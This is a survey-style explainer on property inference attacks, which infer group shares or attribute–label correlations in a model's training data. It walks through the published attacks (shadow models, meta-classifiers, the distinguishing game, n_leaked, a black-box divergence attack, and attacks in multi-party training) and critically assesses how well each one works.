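# Inferring group shares or correlations from a trained model: two kinds of property inference attack and their defences

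## What a trained model can reveal about its training data as a whole

A machine-learning model learns its task from a collection of examples, called the training data, and someone with access to the trained model can often infer facts about those examples. Property inference, which some researchers call distribution inference, concerns facts about the collection as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it, or about the wider population the examples came from. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues started this line of work. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) credit them with attacks that recovered the accent of the speakers in a model's training recordings, although the model was meant only to turn speech into text.

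An income classifier shows how property inference differs from related attacks. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) trained neural networks on 50,000 American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. Each record lists facts such as state, schooling, race and sex, together with the person's income bracket, which is the label, or the outcome the model learns to predict. The sensitive attribute, or the characteristic that the data holder wants to keep private, is marital status, which Kabir and colleagues reduce to married or single.

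Suppose Maria may be one of the 50,000 people in the training set. An attacker who tries to find out whether her record is there is attempting membership inference. If he already knows her schooling, state and income bracket, and uses the model to guess whether she is married, he is attempting attribute inference. In property inference, he tries to learn about the group as a whole, such as what fraction of the 50,000 are married or how closely marriage is associated with high income among them. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) make the same distinctions in *SoK*, a survey that recasts privacy attacks as formal games.

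Suri and Evans argue that the attack's target is the distribution behind the data, not the particular dataset. This distinction rarely matters when the attacker is inferring a group's share. If half of a population is married, more than 95% of random samples of 50,000 people will be between 49.5% and 50.5% married.

The names of these attacks are used inconsistently. Suri and Evans complain that property inference has also been called attribute inference. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that several parties train jointly, does the reverse, using "property inference" for an attack that guesses one person's sensitive attribute. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, uses the term for facts that hold for only some of the training inputs, for instance that Alice appears in some of the photos used to train a gender classifier.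 Recent usage has mostly settled on properties of the training set as a whole. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the fraction of the training set with a certain sensitive attribute as its example, and *QuanText* (2026) contrasts aggregate properties with the attributes of individual records.

Overall statistics about training data can be sensitive, though the reasons are less obvious than for a patient's diagnosis. Suri and Evans mention a lender whose scoring model might reveal the racial make-up of its past customers, and a company whose spam filter might reveal the tone of its email. If 80% of the messages are negative near the end of a financial quarter, instead of the usual 50%, an outsider could guess that business is bad. Correlations can be just as sensitive. In *Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models*, Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2024) imagine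 a depression-scoring model that reveals a link between living in the inner city and having used illegal drugs. Salem and colleagues point out that an auditor could also use these techniques to check a model's training data for under-represented groups.

### What the attacker works with

With black-box access, the attacker can only send records to the model and read its answers. The answers often include a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class. If the attacker sees only the predicted class, the access is called label-only. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

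The attacker cannot read a group's share directly from the model's parameters or answers, so he usually trains a classifier to infer it. He first collects auxiliary data, records that resemble the training data but are not part of them, and draws many practice sets from these, some with 30% married people and some with 50%. He then trains a separate classifier, called a shadow model, on each practice set. Because he chose each set's share of married people, he can train another classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict that share from a shadow model's parameters or from its answers to a batch of queries. Finally, he applies the meta-classifier to the real model. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes these steps for the black-box version, using the gender ratio in a race classifier's training data as its example.

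The most demanding assumption in this method is that the attacker has auxiliary data, because someone who holds records much like the training set already has a fair idea of what is in it. Creţu and colleagues avoid this assumption by training their shadow models on synthetic records. Kabir and colleagues use the confidence scores directly, without shadow models, but their attacker has to know the label and every non-sensitive attribute of each person studied.

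Differential privacy, the best-known formal protection for training data, does not address property inference. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of a computation's results only slightly. In the form that De Cristofaro gives, a randomised procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record and any set R of possible results,

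Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. Such a guarantee limits what anyone can learn about Maria from her presence in the data. But taking Maria out of 50,000 records moves the share of married people by about a thousandth of a percentage point, so the guarantee gives no reason to expect that the share itself will stay hidden. Suri and Evans add that most differentially private methods aim to keep aggregate statistics as accurate as possible while they protect the individual.

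### Group share and label correlation

Most published property inference attacks try to infer a group's share of the training data. Kabir and colleagues write that existing attacks infer properties "such as group size rather than the correlation between sensitive attributes and outputs", and their own work focuses on that correlation.

A two-by-two table defines both targets exactly. Let S be 1 for a married person and 0 for a single one, and let Y be 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. Let p be the share of records with S=1, q the share with Y=1, and p11 the share with both.

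| | High income (Y=1) | Low income (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married (S=1) | p11 | p − p11 | p |
| Single (S=0) | q − p11 | 1 − p − q + p11 | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The group share is p. The label correlation is the Pearson correlation between S and Y, which for two yes-or-no variables comes to

(p11 − pq) / √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

If marriage and income were unrelated, a fraction pq of the records would show both, so the numerator is the excess over pq. The denominator rescales this excess to lie between −1 and 1. The choice of which income bracket counts as 1 is arbitrary, and swapping the two flips the sign, so Kabir and colleagues consider only the size of the correlation.

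Here are three training sets of 1,000 people each.

| | Married, high | Married, low | Single, high | Single, low | Group share | Label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 0 |
| Table B | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Table C | 160 | 40 | 340 | 460 | 20% | 0.3 |

In all three tables, half the people have a high income, so q is 0.5. The numerator for Table A is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Table B gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6, and Table C gives (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.3.

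The share and the correlation do not determine each other. Someone who knew the share exactly still could not tell Table A from Table B. A correlation of 0.3 does not imply a share of 20% either, because a table with cells of 325, 175, 175 and 325 has the same correlation but half the people in it are married. The two do constrain each other a little. If 20% are married and incomes are evenly split, the correlation must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Anyone who knows p, q and the correlation can fill in the whole table.

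The experiments of Kabir and colleagues rely on this independence. They draw training sets with a chosen ratio of single to married people and a separately chosen correlation, and they keep the labels evenly split. A ratio of 4 and a correlation of 0.3 produce Table C. For the census data, they held the ratio at 1 and drew 19 training sets with correlations from 0 to −0.9. Half the people in every set were married, so even a perfect group-share attack would have returned 50% each time. But two attribute inference attacks became steadily more accurate as the correlation strengthened from −0.2 to −0.9.

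The tables show why. In Table B, 80% of high earners are married and 80% of low earners are single, so an attacker who knows only people's income brackets can guess marital status correctly for 800 people out of 1,000. In Table A, the same rule is right for 500. In Table C, 32% of high earners and 8% of low earners are married, so the best guess is "single" whatever the income. That guess is also right for 800 people, but its accuracy comes from the group share, and the correlation adds nothing. A lopsided group share can therefore expose individuals as a strong correlation can, even if the attacker doesn't know anyone's income bracket.

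The distinction between inferring group shares and inferring correlations describes what most researchers have attacked reasonably well, though "group size" only loosely fits one of the three works that Kabir and colleagues cite in its support. In that work, Suri and Evans also inferred the average number of links per node in a citation network, which is not the size of any group. The distinction is hard to find in the definition of an attack. Suri and Evans define an attack as telling apart two possible training distributions, so an attacker could choose Tables A and B as the two candidates. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, counts subgroup proportions, the overall rate of each label, and correlations between attributes and outcomes as targets of the same attack.

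Creţu and colleagues distinguish correlation attacks from property inference, but they usually mean a different correlation, between two input attributes such as age and income in a model that predicts something else. They observe that a dataset can look balanced on age and on income while the older people in it are disproportionately the richer ones. They doubt that anyone would treat the correlation between an input and the label as secret, since the model's whole purpose is to predict the label from the inputs, and their default attacker knows that correlation from the start. Kabir and colleagues disagree, arguing that this correlation is what puts people at risk. They can both be right. A bank can hardly train a useful income model without letting it learn that married people earn more, if they do in its data, but the bank may still object to outsiders measuring how much more.

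### Recorded labels and predicted labels

In the statement by Kabir and colleagues, "output" means the outcome recorded in the training data, as is clear from their formula, which counts records and does not involve a model. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) also traces attribute inference to a correlation between the sensitive attribute and the output, but there the output is f(x), the model's prediction. Kabir and colleagues use this second sense once, when they describe their defence as lowering the correlation with the "model output", although the defence selects training records. The term label correlation refers only to the recorded labels.

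The correlation in a model's predictions can differ greatly from the correlation in the labels. Suppose a classifier for Table B uses only marital status to predict income. To be right as often as possible, it should predict a high income for every married person and a low one for every single person. Its predictions then fill the cells 500, 0, 0 and 500, which gives a correlation of 1, compared with 0.6 in the labels. For Table C, the same rule gives 200, 0, 0 and 800. The correlation is again 1, although it is only 0.3 in the labels. An attacker who sees only predicted labels could not tell which table had the stronger correlation. Confidence scores would help. A well-calibrated model would give a married person an 80% chance of a high income in both tables, but it would give a single person a 20% chance in Table B and a 42.5% chance in Table C.

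Real classifiers have other attributes to draw on, and the gap is often smaller. Fairness researchers call a widening of this gap bias amplification. In an illustration from *DPA* (2024), women appear in 67% of the training images labelled "cooking" and in 90% of the images the model gives that label, an amplification of 23 percentage points. Amplification does not always happen. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) reports figures for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the Adult dataset, an older set of census incomes. In the records, 11% of women and 30% of men earn more than $50,000, and in the predictions 8% and 26% do. Women make up about a third of the data. The predicted rates are too low for both sexes, but the formula gives a correlation between being a woman and earning more than $50,000 of about −0.21 in both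 the records and the predictions.

Creţu and colleagues measured how well predictions can stand in for labels. They generated input records by drawing each attribute separately from its known distribution, sent them to logistic regression models trained on data about football players, and computed the correlation of each attribute with the predicted label. With 100 queries, the result differed from the true label correlation by 0.214 on average, against 0.584 for a random guess between −1 and 1. More queries didn't reduce the error. Part of the remaining error comes from drawing the attributes separately, which removes any correlations between them, rather than from differences between predictions and labels. An error of 0.214 is still large next to the 0.3 that separates Table B from Table C. But the estimates are accurate enough to count against the remark by Kabir and colleagues, a year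 later, that they knew of no method for estimating correlation in the training data.

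## Estimating group shares from a released classifier

The first property inference attacks could only distinguish training sets in which all the data had a property from those in which none did. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013; journal version 2015), were concerned more with trade secrets than privacy, and wanted to find out what a competitor had put in its training set to improve its product. Their first target was a speech recogniser built from hidden Markov models, which represent each sound of a language as a chain of states. They asked whether everyone in its training recordings spoke English with an Indian accent. They trained their own recognisers, some on Indian speakers only and some on speakers with other accents, then recorded 25 means and 25 variances for each sound and trained a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. When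 they kept only the five sounds that differed most, 95% of the cases the tree labelled Indian were correct, and it found 98% of the Indian cases.

Their second target was a support vector machine, a classifier that stores the training examples nearest to the boundary between its classes. It separated web traffic from DNS traffic, the look-ups that turn site names into addresses. They trained 70 such classifiers, half with web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half with web traffic that never did. The meta-classifier found 93% of the Google cases, and 95% of the cases it labelled Google were correct. But in both experiments a "case" was one sound or one stored example, so these percentages don't measure how often an attacker would be right about a whole classifier. Ateniese and colleagues also conceded that training on data this lopsided would probably produce a product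 too poor to sell.

Neural networks posed a new problem, which Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018) solved in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*. A network passes each record through layers of units called neurons, each with its own row of weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights but leaves the network's answers unchanged. The census classifiers that Suri and Evans attacked in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, which can be ordered in about 2 × 10^53 ways. A meta-classifier that reads the weights as one long list would have to learn that all these orderings are equivalent from a few hundred or thousand shadow models.

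The solution is to treat each layer as a set of neurons. Layer by layer, the meta-classifier applies the same small function to every neuron's weights and adds up the results, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the sum. It then predicts the property from these sums. Ganju's master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared this approach with sorting the neurons into a standard order and with treating the network as a graph, and found that the set approach extracted the most information. In one case study, Ganju and colleagues found that a classifier for smiling faces leaked information about how attractive the people in its training photos were.

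### A game with two possible training distributions

Suri and Evans modelled these attacks as a game between a trainer and an attacker. For example, the attacker might want to know whether 50% or 20% of the people in an income classifier's training data are married.

1. Both players can draw records from the same public distribution D. The attacker chooses two functions that alter it, G0 and G1. Here G0(D) is a population in which half the people are married, and G1(D) is one in which 20% are.
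2. The trainer flips a fair coin to pick a bit b, either 0 or 1, and keeps it secret.
3. The trainer draws a training set S from Gb(D) and trains a model M on it.
4. The attacker receives M, or permission to query it, and guesses b.

An attacker who guesses at random is right half the time. The attacker's advantage is the probability of answering "1" when b is 1 minus the probability of answering "1" when b is 0. If a fair coin flip decides b, the advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 95% accuracy is an advantage of 0.9. The attacker can't interfere with training, for example by planting poisoned records.

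The game's main weakness, which Suri and Evans acknowledge, is that real attackers seldom know that the share is one of two particular numbers. They would rather estimate it from scratch, which the game doesn't directly describe.

### Loss test, threshold test and meta-classifier

The loss test requires the least computation of the attacks because the attacker doesn't train any models. He draws one labelled test set from each of two candidate distributions, runs the released model on both sets, and picks the distribution on which the model is more accurate. The test assumes that a model does best on data like its own training data.

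That idea fails when one group is easier to classify. Women in the Adult census records seldom have high incomes, so almost any income classifier will score higher on a test set with more women, whatever data it was trained on. The threshold test corrects for this. The attacker trains 50 shadow models on each candidate distribution and measures the accuracy of all 100 on both test sets. He keeps the test set on which the two groups of shadow models differ more in accuracy, and looks for the cut-off that best separates them. Then he checks which side of the cut-off the released model falls on.

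The third attack is the white-box meta-classifier of Ganju and colleagues, which needs far more computation. Suri and Evans trained 800 shadow models per distribution for it. They also extended it to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images and have weights arranged in small grids. To preserve positions within each grid while ignoring the order of the grids, they flattened each grid in a fixed order before summing across grids.

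To estimate a share directly, Suri and Evans trained the same meta-classifier on shadow models with shares of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and had it output a number instead of a choice. This version of the attack needs more shadow models, but no prior knowledge of two candidate shares. It also did better in the original game. When they picked the candidate closer to the estimated share, accuracy rose by about 4 points for the share of women in a set of celebrity photos and by about 15 points for the share of girls in a set of hand X-rays. They suggest that a meta-classifier trained on the whole range of shares learns how the share itself affects a network, whereas one trained on only two shares can rely on any incidental difference between the two groups of models.

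### A 97% result that fell to 62%

Incidental differences between two sets of models can make them much easier to tell apart. Ganju and colleagues trained a meta-classifier to distinguish income classifiers whose census training data were 38% women from ones whose data were 65% women, and reported 97% accuracy. Suri and Evans closely reproduced the result. They then gave the attacker and the victim separate records, made all training sets the same size, and kept the proportion of high earners the same in both conditions. Accuracy fell to 62%. The threshold test scored 63% with a fraction of the computation.

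The proportion of high earners could reveal the share of women. In the Adult records, 11% of women and 30% of men are high earners. At those rates, raising the share of women from 38% to 65% lowers the share of high earners from about 23% to 18%. A meta-classifier can detect that drop without learning anything else about women. In practice, the drop might still be a useful clue, but only if the attacker knew that nothing else had changed the number of high earners, and a real company's data could differ from the attacker's for many reasons.

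Overlapping records may matter even more. In a separate experiment on networks of computers, some of them infected, Suri and Evans tried to infer how tightly clustered the connections were. When attacker and victim drew on the same pool of data, the attack was almost perfect with only ten models to train the meta-classifier. When their data was separate, the meta-classifier did barely better than chance.

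Suri and Evans conclude that the earlier attacks were recognising other differences between the datasets rather than the property they were meant to infer. That seems to explain most of the 97% accuracy, although 62% is still better than chance. Because Suri and Evans made the three changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed. At least one earlier result held up under the stricter rules. Ganju and colleagues reported 100% accuracy in distinguishing training data with no white people from data that were 87% white, and the meta-classifier still reached 99.9%. The results in doubt are those that compare two middling shares, the comparison an attacker would most often care about.

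### How many records is an attack worth?

An accuracy of 95% is more impressive when the two candidate shares are 50% and 52% than when they are 50% and 100%. To put attacks on one scale, Suri and Evans compare them with a person who has no model but can draw records from the training distribution and look at them. They call the number of records this person would need to match the attack n_leaked. For an attack with accuracy ω, the formula is

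n_leaked = log( 4ω(1 − ω) ) / log r

where r measures how similar the two candidate shares are. To find r, divide the smaller share by the larger, do the same with the two shares of people outside the group, and take whichever result is closer to 1.

With shares of 0.5 and 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.95, this is log 0.19 / log 0.5, or 2.4, which the paper gives as about 3. With shares of 0.5 and 0.52 and the same accuracy, it is about 42.

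These numbers are minimums, and the second is a very low one. The formula comes from an upper limit on how accurate anyone could be with n records. To derive that limit, Suri and Evans replace the average evidence in a record with the most a record could contain. When the shares are 50% and 52%, each married person is weak evidence for the higher share and each single person is almost equally strong evidence for the lower one, so most of the evidence cancels out, which the formula ignores. Someone who drew 42 records and counted the married people would pick the right distribution only about 55% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, they would need about 6,800 records.

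For attacks that estimate the share directly, there is a simpler formula:

n_leaked = α(1 − α) / ω

Here α is the true share and ω is the squared error of the estimate. This formula is exact, because a sample of n records has an expected squared error of α(1 − α)/n. The table gives Suri and Evans's results, the typical error (the square root of the squared error), and the squared error from always answering 50%.

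| Share estimated | Squared error | Typical error, in points | Squared error of always answering 50% | Mean n_leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Census | 0.053 | 23 | 0.10 | 8.8 |
| White people, Census | 0.091 | 30 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| Women, celebrity photos | 0.030 | 17 | 0.10 | 10.6 |
| Young people, celebrity photos | 0.047 | 22 | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| Girls, bone-age X-rays | 0.001 | 3 | 0.04 | 269.4 |

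The bone-age classifiers estimate from a hand X-ray whether a child is older than 11. An attacker can use their parameters to infer the share of girls in the training data to within about 3 percentage points, which is as accurate as an estimate from about 270 of the children's records. Suri and Evans could not explain why this dataset leaks so much more than the others.

The other four results are weaker than they look. Suri and Evans call the attacks quite successful in most cases and point out that n_leaked exceeds 5 in every row, but blindly answering 50% every time also gives a respectable n_leaked. If the true share is 40%, the squared error of that answer is 0.01 and n_leaked is 24. It is 5.3 for a true share of 30%, 1.8 for 20% and 0.6 for 10%. By symmetry, the average over the tenths from 10% to 90% is 7.9, excluding 50%, where n_leaked would be infinite. So the 8.8 for women in the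 Census data is no evidence of a leak. The squared error is better evidence, since 0.053 is about half of what blind guessing gives. Even so, an estimate that is typically off by 23 points would be of little use to a lender's competitor. For race, as Suri and Evans say, the attack does little better than a blind guess.

The two-way game gave similar results. For the share of women in the Census data, the two shares had to be 50 percentage points apart before the best attack averaged 75% accuracy. The gap was 60 points for the share of white people and 20 for the X-rays. The meta-classifier takes a lot of computation, but the threshold test still beat it in about 30% of the experiments.

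Extreme shares were much easier to distinguish. On the Census data, accuracy was close to 100% whenever one of the two training sets had no women or no men, whatever the share in the other. Detecting whether a group is present at all is called *property existence*, which *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes as the special case in which one of the two shares is zero. On the celebrity photos, accuracy was far from perfect even when one sex was missing entirely, perhaps because those classifiers have to infer a person's sex from the picture, whereas the Census classifiers receive it as an input.

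The meta-classifier can work from part of the network, since Suri and Evans found that one or a few layers, often those nearest the input, held most of the information. On the X-rays, a meta-classifier trained on only 10 or 40 shadow models did better on average with the first layer alone than with all three, though its results varied more. An attacker who can't train 1,600 shadow models may therefore still have a usable white-box attack.

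### A stronger attack without the parameters

A year after the workshop paper, *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a black-box attack that beat the white-box meta-classifier in most of the paper's tests. The new attack compares confidence scores record by record, whereas the loss and threshold tests reduce all of a model's answers to one accuracy figure.

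The attacker trains 50 shadow models on each candidate distribution, as for the threshold test. He then sends one batch of records, half from each distribution, to the real model and to every shadow model. To compare a shadow model N with the real model M, he computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and averages it over the batch:

D(N‖M) = average over records x of Σ N(x)_c · log( N(x)_c / M(x)_c )

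The sum runs over the classes c, and N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to class c for record x. The result is zero if the two models always agree. The attacker then pairs shadow models, one from each candidate distribution. Each pair votes for the distribution whose model has the smaller divergence, and the vote counts for more when the difference between the two divergences is larger.

Suppose the real model gives a person a 70% chance of a high income. A shadow model from the 50%-married distribution gives 80%, and one from the 20%-married distribution gives 72%. The divergences are about 0.026 and 0.001, so on this record the pair counts as a vote for 20%. One record is weak evidence, but the attack can draw on many records and 2,500 possible pairs. Suri and colleagues use a random 80% of the pairs to save time.

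They tested the attack on a newer census dataset, hospital records from Texas, and the celebrity photos and X-rays. The next table shows how often each attack distinguished a 50% share from a 20% share.

| Model's task | Share inferred | Threshold test | New black-box attack | White-box meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women | 50.0% | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Income | White people | 53.2% | 92.4% | 74.2% |
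| Surgical procedure | Women | 50.0% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Smiling | Women | 54.4% | 89.6% | 57.6% |
| Mouth open | High cheekbones | 50.0% | 84.6% | 95.8% |
| Mouth open | Wavy hair | 52.0% | 56.8% | 92.0% |
| Bone age | Girls | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The surgical classifiers had seemed safe from every earlier attack. Suri and colleagues still write that these classifiers leak very little, which is hard to reconcile with their 89.3% result. More generally, a failed attack is poor evidence that a model is safe. An attacker with the parameters can always ignore them and use only the model's outputs, so the white-box meta-classifier's 50.0% result must reflect a weakness in the method. Suri and colleagues attribute this weakness to the large number of parameters the meta-classifier has to process.

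The 89.8% accuracy for the share of women corresponds to an n_leaked of only 2.1 records, which is again a minimum. Someone counting the women in a sample of real records would need about 15 records to tell 50% from 20% that reliably. An attack that matches 15 records is useful for telling a balanced dataset from a lopsided one, but not for telling whether the share is 45% or 50%.

The black-box attack nearly failed for wavy hair and open mouths, which have almost no correlation, while the white-box attack reached 92%. A likely reason is that a classifier that can't identify a group exactly averages over members and non-members it can't tell apart. That average changes with the group's share if members tend to have a different label from non-members. Otherwise, the share has little effect on the model's answers, though it may still affect the parameters. This fits one of three causes of leakage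 that Naidu cites from Hartmann and colleagues (2023), which is that a model learns to associate features with labels. The other two are a poor fit between the model's built-in assumptions and the data, and the limited size of any training set.

However, a stronger correlation does not mean a bigger leak. Across four pairs of task and group in the celebrity photos, with correlations of about 0, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, the attack's average accuracy was 62%, 85%, 86% and 77%. These averages cover tests of a 50% share against every other multiple of 10%, including the easy cases of 0% and 100%. With the X-rays, Suri and colleagues swapped the task and the property, so that the model predicted sex and the attacker inferred the share of younger children. The correlation stayed the same, but the attack's average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 99.8%.

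### What the attacker can do without

Suri and colleagues found that the attack still works with fewer shadow models or without confidence scores. For the share of women in the census data, average accuracy was 73% with five shadow models per distribution, 82.5% with 50 and 90% with 400. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can treat it as 99% confidence in that class and 1% in the other. Average accuracy then falls from 82.5% to 77%, but querying ten slightly altered copies of each record and averaging the labels brings it back to 80.5%.

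Guessing the right kind of model is more important. Against a two-layer neural network trained on the census data, shadow networks with two or three layers did equally well, but shadow random forests averaged 70% accuracy and linear models 57%. Simple target models were the most exposed, and when the target and shadow models were both linear, the attack was right every time.

Image classifiers often start from a ready-made network that turns pictures into features, and in the earlier bone-age experiments the attacker and victim used the same one. When the victim instead trained a network from scratch and the attacker's shadow models were two-layer networks built on the ready-made features, average attack accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88%. Accuracy was still high, so a shared starting point explains only part of why the X-ray models leak so much. For the share of women in the celebrity photos,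 average accuracy fell from 85% to 71% when only the attacker used ready-made features.

The most important assumption in all these experiments, including those of Suri and colleagues, is that the attacker's records come from the same source as the victim's and differ only in the share. An outsider who wants to infer the make-up of a bank's customers may have only a national census to practise on, and the customers will differ from the general population in many other ways. The fall from 97% to 62% shows how sensitive a meta-classifier is to such differences. Suri and colleagues leave attackers with poorer data to future work. They also do not estimate the share directly, which would take much more computing, so their high accuracies are all for choosing between two known candidates.

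Naidu used the same game in 2026 to test black-box attacks on six datasets, mainly to evaluate a defence. For undefended classifiers trained on American census incomes, the attacker's accuracy gap was about 15%, above the 10% threshold for calling a leak detectable. This figure is not comparable with the accuracies above, and it comes from the easiest version of the problem, because each training set contained only one demographic group. Like the Indian-accent test of 2013, the experiment compared a group's complete presence with its complete absence, so it gives little idea of how well an attacker could tell a 20% share from a 50% share.

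## Estimating group shares when several parties pool their data

Organisations that hold similar data sometimes pool it to train a joint model, and any of them may want to learn about the others' data. Two banks might train a shared money-laundering detector because each has records of only part of a criminal's transactions. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, lets them do this without showing each other any records, and guarantees that neither learns anything beyond the result. But the result is a model trained partly on the other bank's customer data, and a bank that can query it may be able to infer what share of those customers are women or have high incomes.

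A contributor is better placed than an outsider to estimate another party's group shares because it knows its own part of the training data and usually the training algorithm. Its records may also resemble the other party's closely enough to serve as auxiliary data. A contributor that supplies honest data has to rely on correlations already in the pooled data, but it can also supply false records to create a correlation that reveals the group share.

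### A contributor that supplies honest data

In *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) attacked a joint model without tampering with its training. They describe their attack as the first to infer dataset properties with only black-box access. For example, an attacker might want to know whether women make up one third or two thirds of the other party's records.

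The attacking party trains 100 shadow models and a meta-classifier much as an outsider would, except that it adds its own real data to every shadow model's training set. It sends the same batch of records, the query set, to each model and joins that model's confidence scores into one list. With 1,000 records and four classes, each list has 4,000 numbers. The meta-classifier, often just a logistic regression, learns to infer the group's share from these lists.

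Zhang and colleagues use a batch of answers because one answer reveals little about the make-up of the data. In the main experiments, one third of the attacker's own records belonged to the group. On the Adult census data, where each party contributed 2,000 records, the group made up either 33% or 50% of the pooled data.

The next table gives the attack's accuracy on real data, where guessing would be right half the time. The correlations are absolute values, and the correlation measure depends on the type of attribute. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues removed the attribute from the data before training.

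| Dataset | Label | Attribute whose share is inferred | Correlation with label | Accuracy with attribute | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Education level | Sex | 0.04 | 83% | 81% |
| Adult | Education level | Income | 0.33 | 98% | 96% |
| Health | Hospital stay | Sex | 0.09 | 61% | 59% |
| Health | Hospital stay | Number of medical claims | 0.13 | 75% | 71% |
| Crime | Local crime rate | Divorce rate | 0.55 | 61% | 59% |
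| Crime | Local crime rate | Income | 0.42 | 78% | 60% |
| Yelp | Positive review | Doctor's specialty | 0.01 | – | 74% |

The Yelp result shows most clearly that an attacker can infer a group's share even when group membership hardly correlates with the label. The joint model predicted whether a review of a doctor was positive. Paediatricians and ophthalmologists get almost equally good reviews, yet the attacker could usually tell which specialty was more common in the other party's data. The specialty was never an input to the model, but reviews of children's doctors use different words from reviews of eye doctors. Similarly, sex hardly correlates with education in the Adult data, but it has a correlation of 0.65 with the "relationship" attribute, which has values such as husband and wife.

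The table doesn't rule out an effect of label correlation. The crime data have the strongest correlation and one of the weakest attacks, but each party contributed only 200 of those records, and the type of model also differs between datasets. In the Adult data, income has a stronger label correlation than sex and leaked more, but it also correlates with more of the other attributes.

The experiments also gave the attacker a lot of auxiliary data. For the Adult dataset, the attacker held 10,000 auxiliary records, five times as many as the other party contributed. With 4,000, the attack's accuracy for sex fell from 83% to 73%, or from 81% to 76% when the training data left out that attribute.

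### Why a share can leak without a label correlation

Zhang and colleagues explain the leak with a hidden variable. Suppose education depends only on skill, and men and women are equally skilled, so sex and education are uncorrelated. Income depends on skill and occupation, and occupation differs between men and women. How strongly a high income indicates skill then depends on the share of women in the data, and so does a model that predicts education from income.

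In an invented example, half of each sex is skilled, and all the skilled people, but nobody else, are highly educated. High incomes are earned by 90% of skilled men, 60% of skilled women, 50% of unskilled men and 20% of unskilled women. In a population of 800 men and 400 women, 720 people have high incomes and 480 of them are skilled, so the model should give a high earner a 67% chance of being highly educated. With 400 men and 800 women, 600 people have high incomes and 420 of them are skilled, so the chance is 70%. For low earners, the chance rises from 25% in the first population to 30% in the second. Sex is uncorrelated with the label, education, in both populations, but an attacker who can measure these small shifts in confidence can tell the populations apart.

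The shifts disappear if the model also receives each person's sex. A high-income man then has a 64% chance of being highly educated and a high-income woman a 75% chance, whatever share of the data is women. So the hidden-variable argument explains why removing a sensitive attribute fails to protect its share, but not why the share leaks when the attribute is an input. In that case the leak must come from imperfect training, such as a model too simple to fit both groups or a training set too small to represent them well.

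To control the correlations, Zhang and colleagues also added an artificial attribute A to the Adult and Health data. They changed some of the other features X, the label Y, or both to correlate with A. The table gives the attack's accuracy when the model's inputs include A and, after the slash, when they don't.

| Attribute A correlates with | Logistic regression, Adult | Logistic regression, Health | Neural network, Adult | Neural network, Health |
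|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features and label | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 90 / 84% | 79 / 95% |
| Label only | 100 / 100% | 99 / 100% | 98 / 98% | 74 / 98% |
| Features only | 65 / 57% | 52 / 41% | 52 / 52% | 52 / 51% |
| Features only, model uses three features | 79 / 75% | 78 / 72% | 51 / 45% | 54 / 63% |

When A correlated with neither, accuracy was close to 50%.

These results support the paper's headline claim less than the real data do. With a label correlation, the attack nearly always worked. Without one, it was close to guessing unless Zhang and colleagues cut the model down to three features and used logistic regression. One likely reason is that the artificial attribute correlated with only one feature in the Adult data and three in the Health data, whereas sex correlates with five of the eleven other attributes in Adult, some of them strongly. Zhang and colleagues also counted correlations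 of 0.09 and 0.13 in the real data as no correlation. The evidence supports leakage at a weak label correlation if the attribute correlates strongly with other features, but not leakage in general without a label correlation.

Removing the attribute A from the model's inputs can make the attack more accurate. For the neural networks on the Health data, the attack's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% and from 74% to 98%. A model that receives A can learn a separate label rate for each group, but a model without it has to average the two rates, and that average changes with the group's share of the data.

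Most of the attack's other results depend on how much the victim's data change the overall mix. When the model was trained only on the victim's data, the group's share of the training set was 33% or 67% instead of 33% or 50%. Accuracy then reached at least 95% in every test where A correlated with the label but was not an input. The attack should weaken with more than two parties, because the attacker can't easily tell whose data caused a shift.

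A finer version of the attack estimates a group's share as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Its estimates for sex in the Adult data were correct 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The attacker can also run this version before and after a new party joins, and attribute any change to the newcomer. This revealed which sex dominated the newcomer's data in 63% to 87% of cases, so the last party to join is more exposed than the original parties.

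### A contributor that adds false records

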